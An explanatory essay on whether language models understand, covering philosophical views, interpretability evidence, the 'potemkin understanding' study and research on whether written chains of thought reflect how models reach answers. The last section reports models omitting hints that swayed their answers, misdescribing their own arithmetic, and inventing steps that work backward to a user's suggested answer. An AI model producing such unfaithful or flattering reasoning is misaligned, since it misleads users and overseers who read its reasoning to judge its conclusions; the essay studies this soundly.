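The weak point is the starting observation, which Cappelen and Dever defend by saying that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, with a success rate they would put well above 99%. But that record comes from judging humans, animals, furniture and simple machines. Cappelen and Dever recognise that if people are really detecting something that usually accompanies a mind, such as being human, their judgement will be unreliable about things that have only one of the two. They reply that people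 readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unfamiliar bodies. This gives their view little support, because in fiction the author decides who has a mind.

Language models make the problem worse because developers trained them to produce text like that of people with minds, and text is the evidence observers use. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the Eliza effect, a long-known tendency to see understanding in anything with a hint of humanlike language, named after a simple 1960s chatbot. Cappelen and Dever answer that Eliza's illusion faded after a few exchanges, whereas people have now talked to language models at great length. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts Cappelen and Dever's complaint that traditional philosophy builds in assumptions about humans, but adds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect such assumptions too.

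Even if Cappelen and Dever's whole thesis is right, it helps little in deciding when to trust a model. They allow that models may reason badly where people reason well. Beliefs, goals and a command of English don't guarantee accuracy, since a radiologist has all three and can still misread a scan.

Bubeck, of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. This position doesn't depend on a theory of understanding. But he has also said that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would. That is a claim about how the model reasons, and a correct proof is not enough to establish it.

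The argument from ability is most persuasive when several abilities occur together. Suppose a system can explain why n² + n + 41 is not prime at n = 40, find where n² + n + 17 fails, pick out the bad step in the bogus proof and then state a rule for every such expression. On an account like de Regt's, which ties understanding to what someone can do with a theory, these abilities are enough for understanding. One of them alone could come from memory or a lucky cue. All four together are much harder to explain that way, especially if the examiner has just invented the cases. Models have also begun to extend knowledge, most obviously by solving open problems in mathematics.

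Some philosophers, including Pelczar in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argue that the right architecture of inputs and outputs is enough for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it. Most people who rely on models want something less sweeping. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she wants right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust the systems. Linzen wants a system to apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. That standard is still a test of ability, but over many more cases than a demonstration usually covers.

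### Tiers of understanding

Cappelen and Dever think that studying the inside of a model can't reveal its mental states. Beckmann and Queloz take nearly the opposite view. They treat understanding as seeing connections, and they look for connections inside the network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations do. They distinguish three tiers of understanding.

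| Tier | What the model connects | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or images of the same thing | An internal pattern that responds to that thing in all its forms, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and changes the output when researchers alter it |
| State of the world | Separate concepts, in facts that happen to be true | Internal links that produce the fact, or an internal record that keeps up with changes and guides the answer |
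| Principled | Many facts, under one rule | A compact mechanism that computes the answers, including answers to new cases |

Their example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Researchers at the company found a pattern of activity in the model that appeared when it was given text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, indirect descriptions of the bridge, or a picture of it. The pattern was strongest for that bridge, so it did not simply stand for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The result matters because a pattern that merely accompanied mentions of the bridge would not have changed the answer.

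A model can have the concepts "Marie Curie" and "physicist" without connecting them. Beckmann and Queloz count a model as understanding the state of the world only if it has learned such connections and, in the more demanding cases, updates its record as things change. Their main evidence for updating is a small network that kept track of the board in the game Othello after being trained only on lists of moves.

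The clock arithmetic network is their example of principled understanding. It learned to treat each number as an angle and to add the angles. A full turn is 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 goes round once and stops at 13, and the network never has to divide. It did this on several circles, going round each at a different speed, and combined the results to find the exact answer. The rule also works for sums that were not in the training examples, so the network no longer needed to have seen a sum before to answer it.

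This is a very clean example from a network that did nothing else. Researchers have found comparable mechanisms in large models, but they are usually messier. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the total at about 92 while others worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. Researchers also dispute whether the sparse autoencoder, one of the main tools for finding concepts, picks out patterns that the model uses. The Golden Gate test is better evidence than most because the researchers intervened in the model rather than only observing it.

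Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that models understand as people do. A model runs crude mechanisms alongside good ones, and they compare it to a huge committee whose members vary wildly in expertise and rarely consult each other. In research they cite, one mechanism handled the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to its content often outweighed it. The model was more likely to accept that apples are fruits because they are edible fruits than to accept an equally valid argument with absurd premises. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle.

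Jack Merullo and colleagues tried to separate a model's memory from its general methods by distinguishing weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter in only a few cases. When they removed the second kind, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. This suggests that memory and general methods are partly distinct inside a model, though a user reading an answer can't see which produced it.

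Another limit is that these mechanisms are fixed during training. Beckmann and Queloz call what a model has already learned to do "crystallized" understanding, and contrast it with "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem. They thought the evidence in 2025 was much better for crystallized understanding than for fluid understanding.

### Several kinds of understanding

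In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 480 researchers in language processing were split on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing that it could and 49% disagreeing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that the disagreement comes partly from assuming there is only one kind of understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer described human understanding as economical, because people need little data and look for a few causes that explain a lot. Astronomy, for example, went from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses, and then to Newton's gravity. Language models instead pick up correlations on a scale that no person could manage. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the models of 2022 mostly lacked humanlike concepts, but they asked whether such correlations might serve the same purpose, or even amount to a new,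 nonhuman form of understanding. They proposed that AI had probably added new species to "a larger zoo of related concepts". Statistical models would do best on problems with a vast record to draw on, and people on problems with little data and clear causes.

Planetary motion also shows what can go wrong with an unfamiliar kind of understanding. Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the known planets fairly well, but it couldn't predict how an extra planet would disturb the others, as Newton's theory can. Someone who tested both only on next month's sky could have missed the difference. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that tests designed for people may not indicate wider abilities in machines. Mitchell repeated the point to Quanta Magazine in August 2026, describing AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommending methods that psychologists use on babies and animals.

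A model that works by an unfamiliar process still has the abilities it has demonstrated, but the unfamiliarity is a reason to test related abilities directly instead of assuming them.

A more serious problem is that "partial understanding" is vague. Its proponents can attribute every success to a good mechanism and every failure to a crude one, much as defenders of approximate retrieval can explain successes by similar training examples and failures by distant ones. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer offer neither their own definition of understanding nor a way to evaluate it. It proposes that anyone who attributes understanding should specify the questions and what counts as an acceptable answer and explanation.

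Beckmann and Queloz are in a stronger position here, provided that researchers identify the mechanism first and then use it to predict the model's errors. For example, if an argument's content overrides its logic in the model's processing, the model should make more errors on valid arguments with absurd premises, and an experiment could have shown otherwise. Almost nobody can yet make this kind of prediction about a model's grasp of contract law. Until someone can, saying that a model partly understands contract law only loosely summarizes its test scores.

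### Outside checking software

Many impressive systems combine a language model with ordinary software. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that advanced reasoning models work partly because such software often guides them and verifies their output, and Mitchell agreed. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs, so some of the system's ability comes from Lean.

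A defender can borrow the systems reply to Searle and attribute understanding to the model and its checking software together. That is reasonable, but it limits the claim to that combination. A mathematician who uses a model with a proof checker and a doctor who uses the same model without one are relying on different systems, and the first system's success is little evidence about the second. Researchers can measure how much the checker contributes by switching it off and testing how often the model's first answer is right and how well the model finds its own mistakes. Checking software can't explain every success, since the unit distance proof did not depend on it.

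Checkers also judge a model's answers earlier, during training by reward, so a critic could say that even a model working alone relies on their judgement. But pupils learn algebra from homework that a teacher has marked, and they can still come to understand it. The harder question is how well a model does on kinds of problems that no program or teacher could have marked reliably.

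## Explaining a concept correctly and failing to use it

If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a language model may explain a concept well and still be unable to use it. An examiner can test this by asking a model to define a concept and then use it.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It answered correctly that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't. The researchers call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the fake façades of Potemkin villages. It occurs when a model defines a concept correctly but then fails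 to use it, in a way that no person who understood the definition would.

### Why exams work for people

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Teachers trust exams anyway because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will keep making the same mistake, so one well-chosen question is enough to reveal it.

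Mancoridis and colleagues define this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each text 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\* itself. So a person who answers every keystone question correctly must have understood the concept.

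Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: the correct one, with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables; a mistaken one, with lines of 5, 8 and 5; and the idea that any three short lines will do. An examiner shows them a 5-7-5 poem and a 4-4-4 poem and asks whether each is a haiku. People with the 5-8-5 idea wrongly reject the first poem, and people who accept any three short lines wrongly accept the second. Only people with the correct idea get both right, so these two questions form a keystone set.

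A language model might have a fourth interpretation that no person has, such as counting syllables correctly except in poems about snow. It would pass the same test without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are valid for models if models can have the same interpretations as people. Strictly, it is enough that models have no misunderstandings that people don't have, even if they aren't capable of every human one.

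A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on more questions of the same kind. But people usually care about exam scores as evidence of how well the model will do other work, and the scores are much weaker evidence if the model can explain concepts correctly but fails to use them.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the group. Each model defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

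The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. One was classification, in which they judged whether an example was an instance of a concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias.

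In the generation task, models had to write their own examples of a concept and meet extra conditions. A literary example might need to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In the editing task, they had to change an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online collection of models' answers, includes an editing question about a first date. John and Alexa each choose whether to dress up. Each gets 5 points if they both dress down and −10 if they choose differently. If they both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3. The model has to make the game symmetric, so that payoffs depend only on what the players choose, not on who they are. Changing Alexa's −3 to 2 makes it symmetric. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL returned the original numbers. Gemini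 2.0 received no credit for payoffs that look symmetric (2 each, 5 each and −10 each), so some of the recorded failures may be marking errors.

### The rates and the dispute over doubling

The potemkin rate covers only concepts that a model defined correctly. For generation and editing, it is simply the share of wrong answers. For classification, where a model can get half the answers right by guessing, the formula is

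potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

An accuracy of 80% therefore gives a rate of 0.4, and guessing gives 1.

| Task | Published rate, all models | Share of answers that were wrong | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The version in the conference proceedings gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

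One published criticism is that doubling the error rate inflates the figures and makes them harder to interpret. The researchers double it so that a rate of 1 corresponds to performing at chance. This is reasonable if a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer and is right half the time when it guesses. A model that knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions then has an accuracy of k + (1 − k)/2, so twice its error rate is 1 − k, the fraction it guessed. On that assumption, a model with 80% accuracy guessed on 40% of the questions.

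But Mancoridis and colleagues also describe the rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, which is not true of the doubled figures. A reader of the published rates would think that models were worst at classification, when they made fewer mistakes there than in the other tasks. In generation and editing, 40% is the actual share of wrong answers, so even without doubling, models often failed to use concepts they had just defined.

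### Whether people would do better

People can also recite a definition without being able to apply it. A correct definition therefore doesn't prove that a person understands a concept either, and some of the models' failures may be ones that people share. The study did not give people the same tasks. Instead, it cites individual mistakes that, it argues, nobody who understood the concept would make. For example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then failed to give a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked. Examples like this show that models make such mistakes, but not how many of the recorded errors are of this kind.

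Some of the tasks would be hard for people too. In one game theory task, a model had to invent a game whose equilibrium has Player 1 choosing the first action with a given probability, say 0.3. At such an equilibrium, Player 2's two options must be equally good. In one solution, Player 2's first option is worth 7 against Player 1's first action, the second option is worth 3 against Player 1's second action, and everything else is worth 0, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. A student who fully understood the concept could still get this wrong without pen and paper.

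The results by subject suggest that this kind of difficulty matters. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1 could usually recognise game theory concepts, getting only 9% of classifications wrong, but it failed 63% of the tasks that required it to construct examples. These figures are rough because each model had only one attempt at generating an example of each concept.

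Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 31% of the questions about classifying biases wrong, but the correct answers were majority votes of three psychologists. Where the vote was two to one, a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the third psychologist.

Mancoridis and colleagues recognised that one correct definition might be too easy a test, so they also looked at models that had also answered four classification questions correctly. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten more questions right. They report that the proportion meeting this standard was 0.19 after a correct definition alone and 0.40 after a definition and four correct classifications. These proportions are low partly because ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. If the answers were independent, a model with 85% accuracy would meet it only 20% of the time, and one with 91% accuracy 39% of the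 time.

### Models that mark their own work

A second procedure needs no human markers. The researchers asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that was not an example. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its answer and asked whether that answer was an instance of the concept. A model that contradicts itself can't have a single consistent interpretation of the concept, even a strange one. The researchers called this incoherence and again doubled the rate of disagreement, so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance.

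Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, brought the total to nine models. The overall score was 0.22, meaning the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself in about 30% of cases. The reasoning models did much better, with 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for o3-mini. This is evidence that training models to write out intermediate steps makes their use of concepts more consistent.

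Consistency is weaker evidence that models understand the concepts, because a model that consistently believed haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern instead of 5-7-5 would get a perfect score. The questions may also have been too easy. In several of the items that Stanford AIMS Lab displays, the text to be judged includes the label "non-example", so a model could answer correctly by reading the label. GPT-4o still got one of these wrong. It wrote a valid non-example of iterated dominance, a method of solving games by eliminating bad strategies, then classified it as an example.

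A broader version of the procedure started with questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. When a model got a question right, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. They also had it write subtly wrong answers and grade those, to check that it didn't simply approve everything. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then graded that answer as incorrect.

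Any such disagreement shows that the model made a mistake, either in answering or in grading. The procedure misses cases where the model approves its own wrong answer, so Mancoridis and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound. Overall, the models' grades were wrong in 31% of cases, which the paper doubles to get its published figure of 0.62. The reasoning models had no clear advantage. On this wider range of questions, o3-mini's figure was 0.66, although it had hardly ever contradicted itself on the fixed list of 32 concepts.

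### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of these tests on models from 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab lists results for eleven models, none from that year. Its ranking isn't a sound comparison even of older models, because different models answered different questions. Companies have since replaced the tested models several times, so it would be a mistake to quote the published rates as the failure rates of current systems.

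*Scaffolding the Strategist* (July 2026) tested small OpenAI models on Hotelling markets, a standard economic model in which sellers compete by choosing where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in up to a third of cases but carried it out in only 1 of 135. In its best condition, the newer GPT-5-mini described the correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same percentage, which the paper describes as fully closing the gap between describing the strategy and using it.

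However, the averages can be equal even if the model described and played the strategy correctly in different cases. With 27 cases in each condition, 25.9% is 7 cases, yet the paper's table still lists a gap of 14.8% there, or 4 cases. GPT-5-mini probably described the strategy correctly but played it wrongly in 4 cases, and did the reverse in 4 others. Even this newer model often got only one of the two right. But it is a small, cheap model that also got the description wrong most of the time, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

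The other paper, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), tested how well models judge definitions that someone else had written. Its researchers had expected models to be very good at recognising correct ones. The models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context. But when the context was right, they often failed to notice that part of a definition was missing, and they rejected some correct definitions, even though they know the vocabulary well.

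### Comparing 9.9 and 9.11

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that the gap between explaining and doing comes from the way language models are built. The main example is an elementary school question: which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11? Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, explaining that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which is a reason to choose 9.9. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and brought up software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

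Both models that judged 9.11 larger than 9.9 could still explain how to compare decimals by lining up the decimal points and comparing the digits from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4 even used these two numbers as its teaching example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger. Children also make this mistake, because they read the 11 as bigger than the 9. But it would be much stranger for a child to compare the numbers correctly when demonstrating the method and get them wrong when asked which is larger.

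The first of three causes Zhang proposes is that a model learns what a symbol means from all its uses at once. When Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, the words "9.11 is a", its likely continuations included "day" and "tragedy", from the attacks of 11 September. After "9.9 is a", they included "number" and "decimal". This interference could well explain a wrong answer, but a question about which number is larger also gives the model the context it needs to interpret 9.11 as a number.

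The second claim is that these networks can't calculate and have to memorise results. A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which transform the combined result. Zhang argues that attention can only average the information already in the tokens, so the feed-forward layers must produce the answer to 43 × 78, and since they can't multiply exactly, training leads them to store answers.

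This argument is much less convincing. Attention layers in a standard transformer transform the information they combine as well as averaging it. A network only needs to approximate multiplication well enough to pick the right digits. The small network described earlier, which learned clock arithmetic, moved from memorised answers to a general rule through ordinary training. In any case, comparing 9.9 with 9.11 doesn't require multiplication.

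Zhang's experimental support comes from LLaMA2-7B. As the model worked on sums and products, the similarity between its internal state and its final state rose steadily, from about 0.07 in the early layers to 0.48 in the late ones. Zhang interprets this as gradual pattern-fitting, but a network that carried out a real method in stages would also get closer to its answer from layer to layer.

The third cause is the most plausible and the most relevant to potemkins. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, including passages that explain how to compare decimals and passages that compare them. Nothing in that training requires the model to use the explanation when it predicts the comparison. Training by reward changes this to some extent, because a model gets more answers right when it writes out a procedure and follows it.

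Zhang accepts that writing out steps helps. A model that can't compute 23 × 17 in one step can write 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, then add them to get 391. Zhang regards this, like calling a calculator, as a way around the limitation, and expects the underlying problem to persist in larger models and other model families. The problem may well persist in what a model can do without writing anything down. It matters less to someone who relies on the finished answer, since people also do long multiplication on paper and nobody takes that as a sign that they don't understand it.

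### Success and explanation can separate in both directions

Models can also be better at doing something than at judging or explaining it. In 2023, Peter West and colleagues proposed the "generative AI paradox", the hypothesis that models can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. In their experiments, models often equalled or beat people at producing text and images but did worse than people at picking out correct answers or answering questions about the work. The models they tested are now several generations old.

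Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, looked for cases where a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded with a wrong explanation or failed with a correct one, and used GPT-5.2 as a check. The experiments ran from late December 2025 to late January 2026. The model received measurements, proposed an explanation of what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result. The change counted as a success if performance improved, and the explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as the model had predicted.

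| | Making compiled programs run faster | Tuning the training of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could observe | Indirect signs of what the processor was doing | Direct measures of how training was going |
| Possible changes | 12 | 24 |
| Successful actions | 72% | 60% |
| Correct explanations | 41% | 90% |

In one of the compiler cases, Claude suggested changing a program so that the processor would handle several numbers at once, and predicted that this would reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. The program got faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so the improvement must have come from something else. In the neural network experiment, Claude correctly worked out that a change of training method had made training unstable. It then tried a standard remedy, limiting the size of each adjustment,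 but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the two fields differ in many ways besides how much the model could observe, so the experiment can't establish why the pattern reversed. The compiler gains were also small, at most 1.3% in the cache example, so some apparent successes could be random variation in running time, even though the experimenter repeated each run. In follow-up tests with different amounts of history, average success rates were only 20% to 33%, so the 72% figure may depend heavily on the set-up.

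Chacón Sartori draws a larger conclusion, that the model's actions are not based on its explanations. Philosophers call the missing link the basing relation. To know something, a person must believe it because of their evidence, not just have the evidence. The percentages don't establish that this link is missing. If 60% of actions succeeded and 90% of explanations were correct in the same set of trials, then both were right in at least 50% of trials. At least five out of six successful actions in the neural network experiment therefore came with a correct explanation. The compiler results are better evidence that actions and explanations are separate, because the model must have succeeded with a wrong explanation in at least 31% of all trials, or more than four in ten of its successes.

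When Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 used their extended reasoning modes, the rate of mismatches between their explanations and results fell from 50% to 20%. Performance didn't improve, though, and the largest speedup came in standard mode. Chacón Sartori suggests that the models became more cautious about acting on uncertain ideas. None of these results shows whether an explanation influenced the action that followed. To find out, a researcher would have to change the explanation and see whether the model acts differently.

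## Whether the reasoning a model writes is the reasoning that gives its answer

Researchers have tested whether a model's chain of thought gives its answer. They plant a hint in the question, alter a step in the reasoning, train a model on steps from the wrong problem, or replace the reasoning with dots, and then check whether the answer changes. The results matter to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its conclusion.

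An explanation is plausible if it convinces readers and gives a valid route to the answer, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chains of thought. If someone remembers from a textbook that n² + n + 41 is not prime when n = 40, but writes out a valid derivation as if they had just found it, their explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

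A chain of thought can be unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the answer, or because the answer never depended on it. It can also contribute to the answer in a way readers would not guess from its words. Each experiment tests only some of these possibilities.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a separate last digit. Anthropic's researchers traced which internal patterns, called features, contributed to the answer. One feature, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, led to the estimate of about 92. Another, for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, led to the final 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

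The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it got the sum. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features that produced its "95" were the same as before, and they do not carry the 1.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal dates from 1960, so that volume came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to compute the last digit. Other models use different methods that are just as unlike the one taught in school. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized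 models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix.

Anthropic's researchers, like Zhang on decimals, think the mismatch comes from training, in which the model learned to do addition and to explain it in separate ways. But the model gave this explanation after its answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15" first, it could have used that line to work out the rest. So the case shows that a model can misreport its method when asked, but it doesn't show whether the steps in a chain of thought produce the answer.

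### Hints that the model does not mention

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading patterns into the example questions before the real one. For instance, if the answer to every example is option A, a model may choose A again and give other reasons for it. According to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the models wrote plausible reasoning that left out the pattern. Those models are now obsolete, but in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found something similar in reasoning models. When a hint in the prompt influenced the answer, the models mentioned it less than 20% of the time in many settings, though much more often in others.

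These experiments are convincing because they don't require anyone to interpret the reasoning. If a model reliably answers B without the hint and D with it, the hint caused the change, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention it is incomplete.

Anthropic's researchers studied one such case by examining the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Its features showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that one instead. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the same model did calculate the root of 64, and it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

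So the same model wrote out the steps it had used for a calculation it could do, but made up steps for one it couldn't. If a person gives a model a conclusion to check, the model may work backward from that conclusion to produce a derivation that reaches it.

### Altering and removing steps

If a chain of thought produces the answer, damaging it should change the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this idea to score each step of a model's reasoning. They cut off the reasoning after the step and added "The final result is" to make the model answer immediately. They measured the probability of the model's original answer at that point, then slightly changed the numbers in the step and measured again.

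They did this with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead the model to the answer by itself. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.31 when they aren't. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.09)/2, or 0.05. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average.

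A 2026 revision of the study tests newer open models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. They also retrained a smaller model on shortened chains. Its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a cut of a third, though the paper reports it as 66%. Accuracy stayed at 88%.

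A reasoning step can be a genuine check even if it doesn't change the answer, as when a person adds up a bill twice and gets the same total. Zhao and colleagues therefore corrupted the earlier steps and left a correct check in place to see whether the model would use it. In one example, the model used the check to recover the right answer. In another, it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer, although a reader would have taken the check as a reason for confidence.

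Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the model's preferred answer at each step of its reasoning. The model typically went from passing guesses to a stable answer within a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the text by up to 55% with a negligible effect on accuracy. The steps before that point may still have contributed to the answer.

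The strongest commercial models show similar behaviour. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, planted errors in the reasoning of eleven leading models and found that in roughly a fifth of trials the written reasoning did not determine the answer. The study inferred this from answers that stayed the same despite the error, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous. Someone who reads "7 × 8 = 54" in their own notes and still gets the right total may have ignored the notes or noticed the mistake.

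*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity (2026)* removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models that were trained to reason through rewards depended more on individual sentences. But the main comparison used school arithmetic and judging whether a short text is positive or negative. Current models can do much of this without writing out any reasoning, so no single sentence contributes much.

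### Steps from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's reasoning steps have to be relevant to the problem. They work with Subbarao Kambhampati, who suspects that reasoning models rely on approximate retrieval. Reasoning in English is hard to check, so they trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, where software can check every step.

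The steps came from a standard search method called A\*. It scores each square by adding the number of moves from the start to the number of columns and rows between the square and the goal. A square 4 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. A\* explores the square with the lowest score next. One network learned from 500,000 mazes, each paired with the correct path and the record of its own search. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but each was paired with the search record of a different maze.

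| What the network saw in training | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes and correct paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Also the search record for that maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Also the search record for a different maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant records helped as much as the correct ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another type of training maze, the network with irrelevant records did much better on the cave-like mazes, solving 95.4% of them against 62.1%.

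They then trained the networks further with a reward that depended on the path, not the record. In the repeat experiment, the network that had learned from correct records improved from solving 56.2% of mazes like those it had trained on to solving 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The standard for validity was strict, since one illegal step made a record of perhaps thousands of tokens invalid. Still, the result supports Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic, who told Quanta Magazine that he doubts training by reward encourages models to write faithful reasoning.

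The swapping experiment is limited evidence about ordinary reasoning models. A network trained on irrelevant records has to find its path without using them, but one trained on relevant records may still use them. When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they swapped more. They conclude that consistent text matters more than correct text, but the initial fall could also mean that the network had been relying on the correct records.

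### Dots in place of words

Irrelevant text can help because every extra token gives the network another position at which to calculate. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, using text with no content. They trained a tiny network, with 34 million adjustable numbers, to tell whether a list of two-digit codes contained three whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. For example, 01, 27 and 82 qualify because 0 + 2 + 8 and 1 + 7 + 2 both equal 10.

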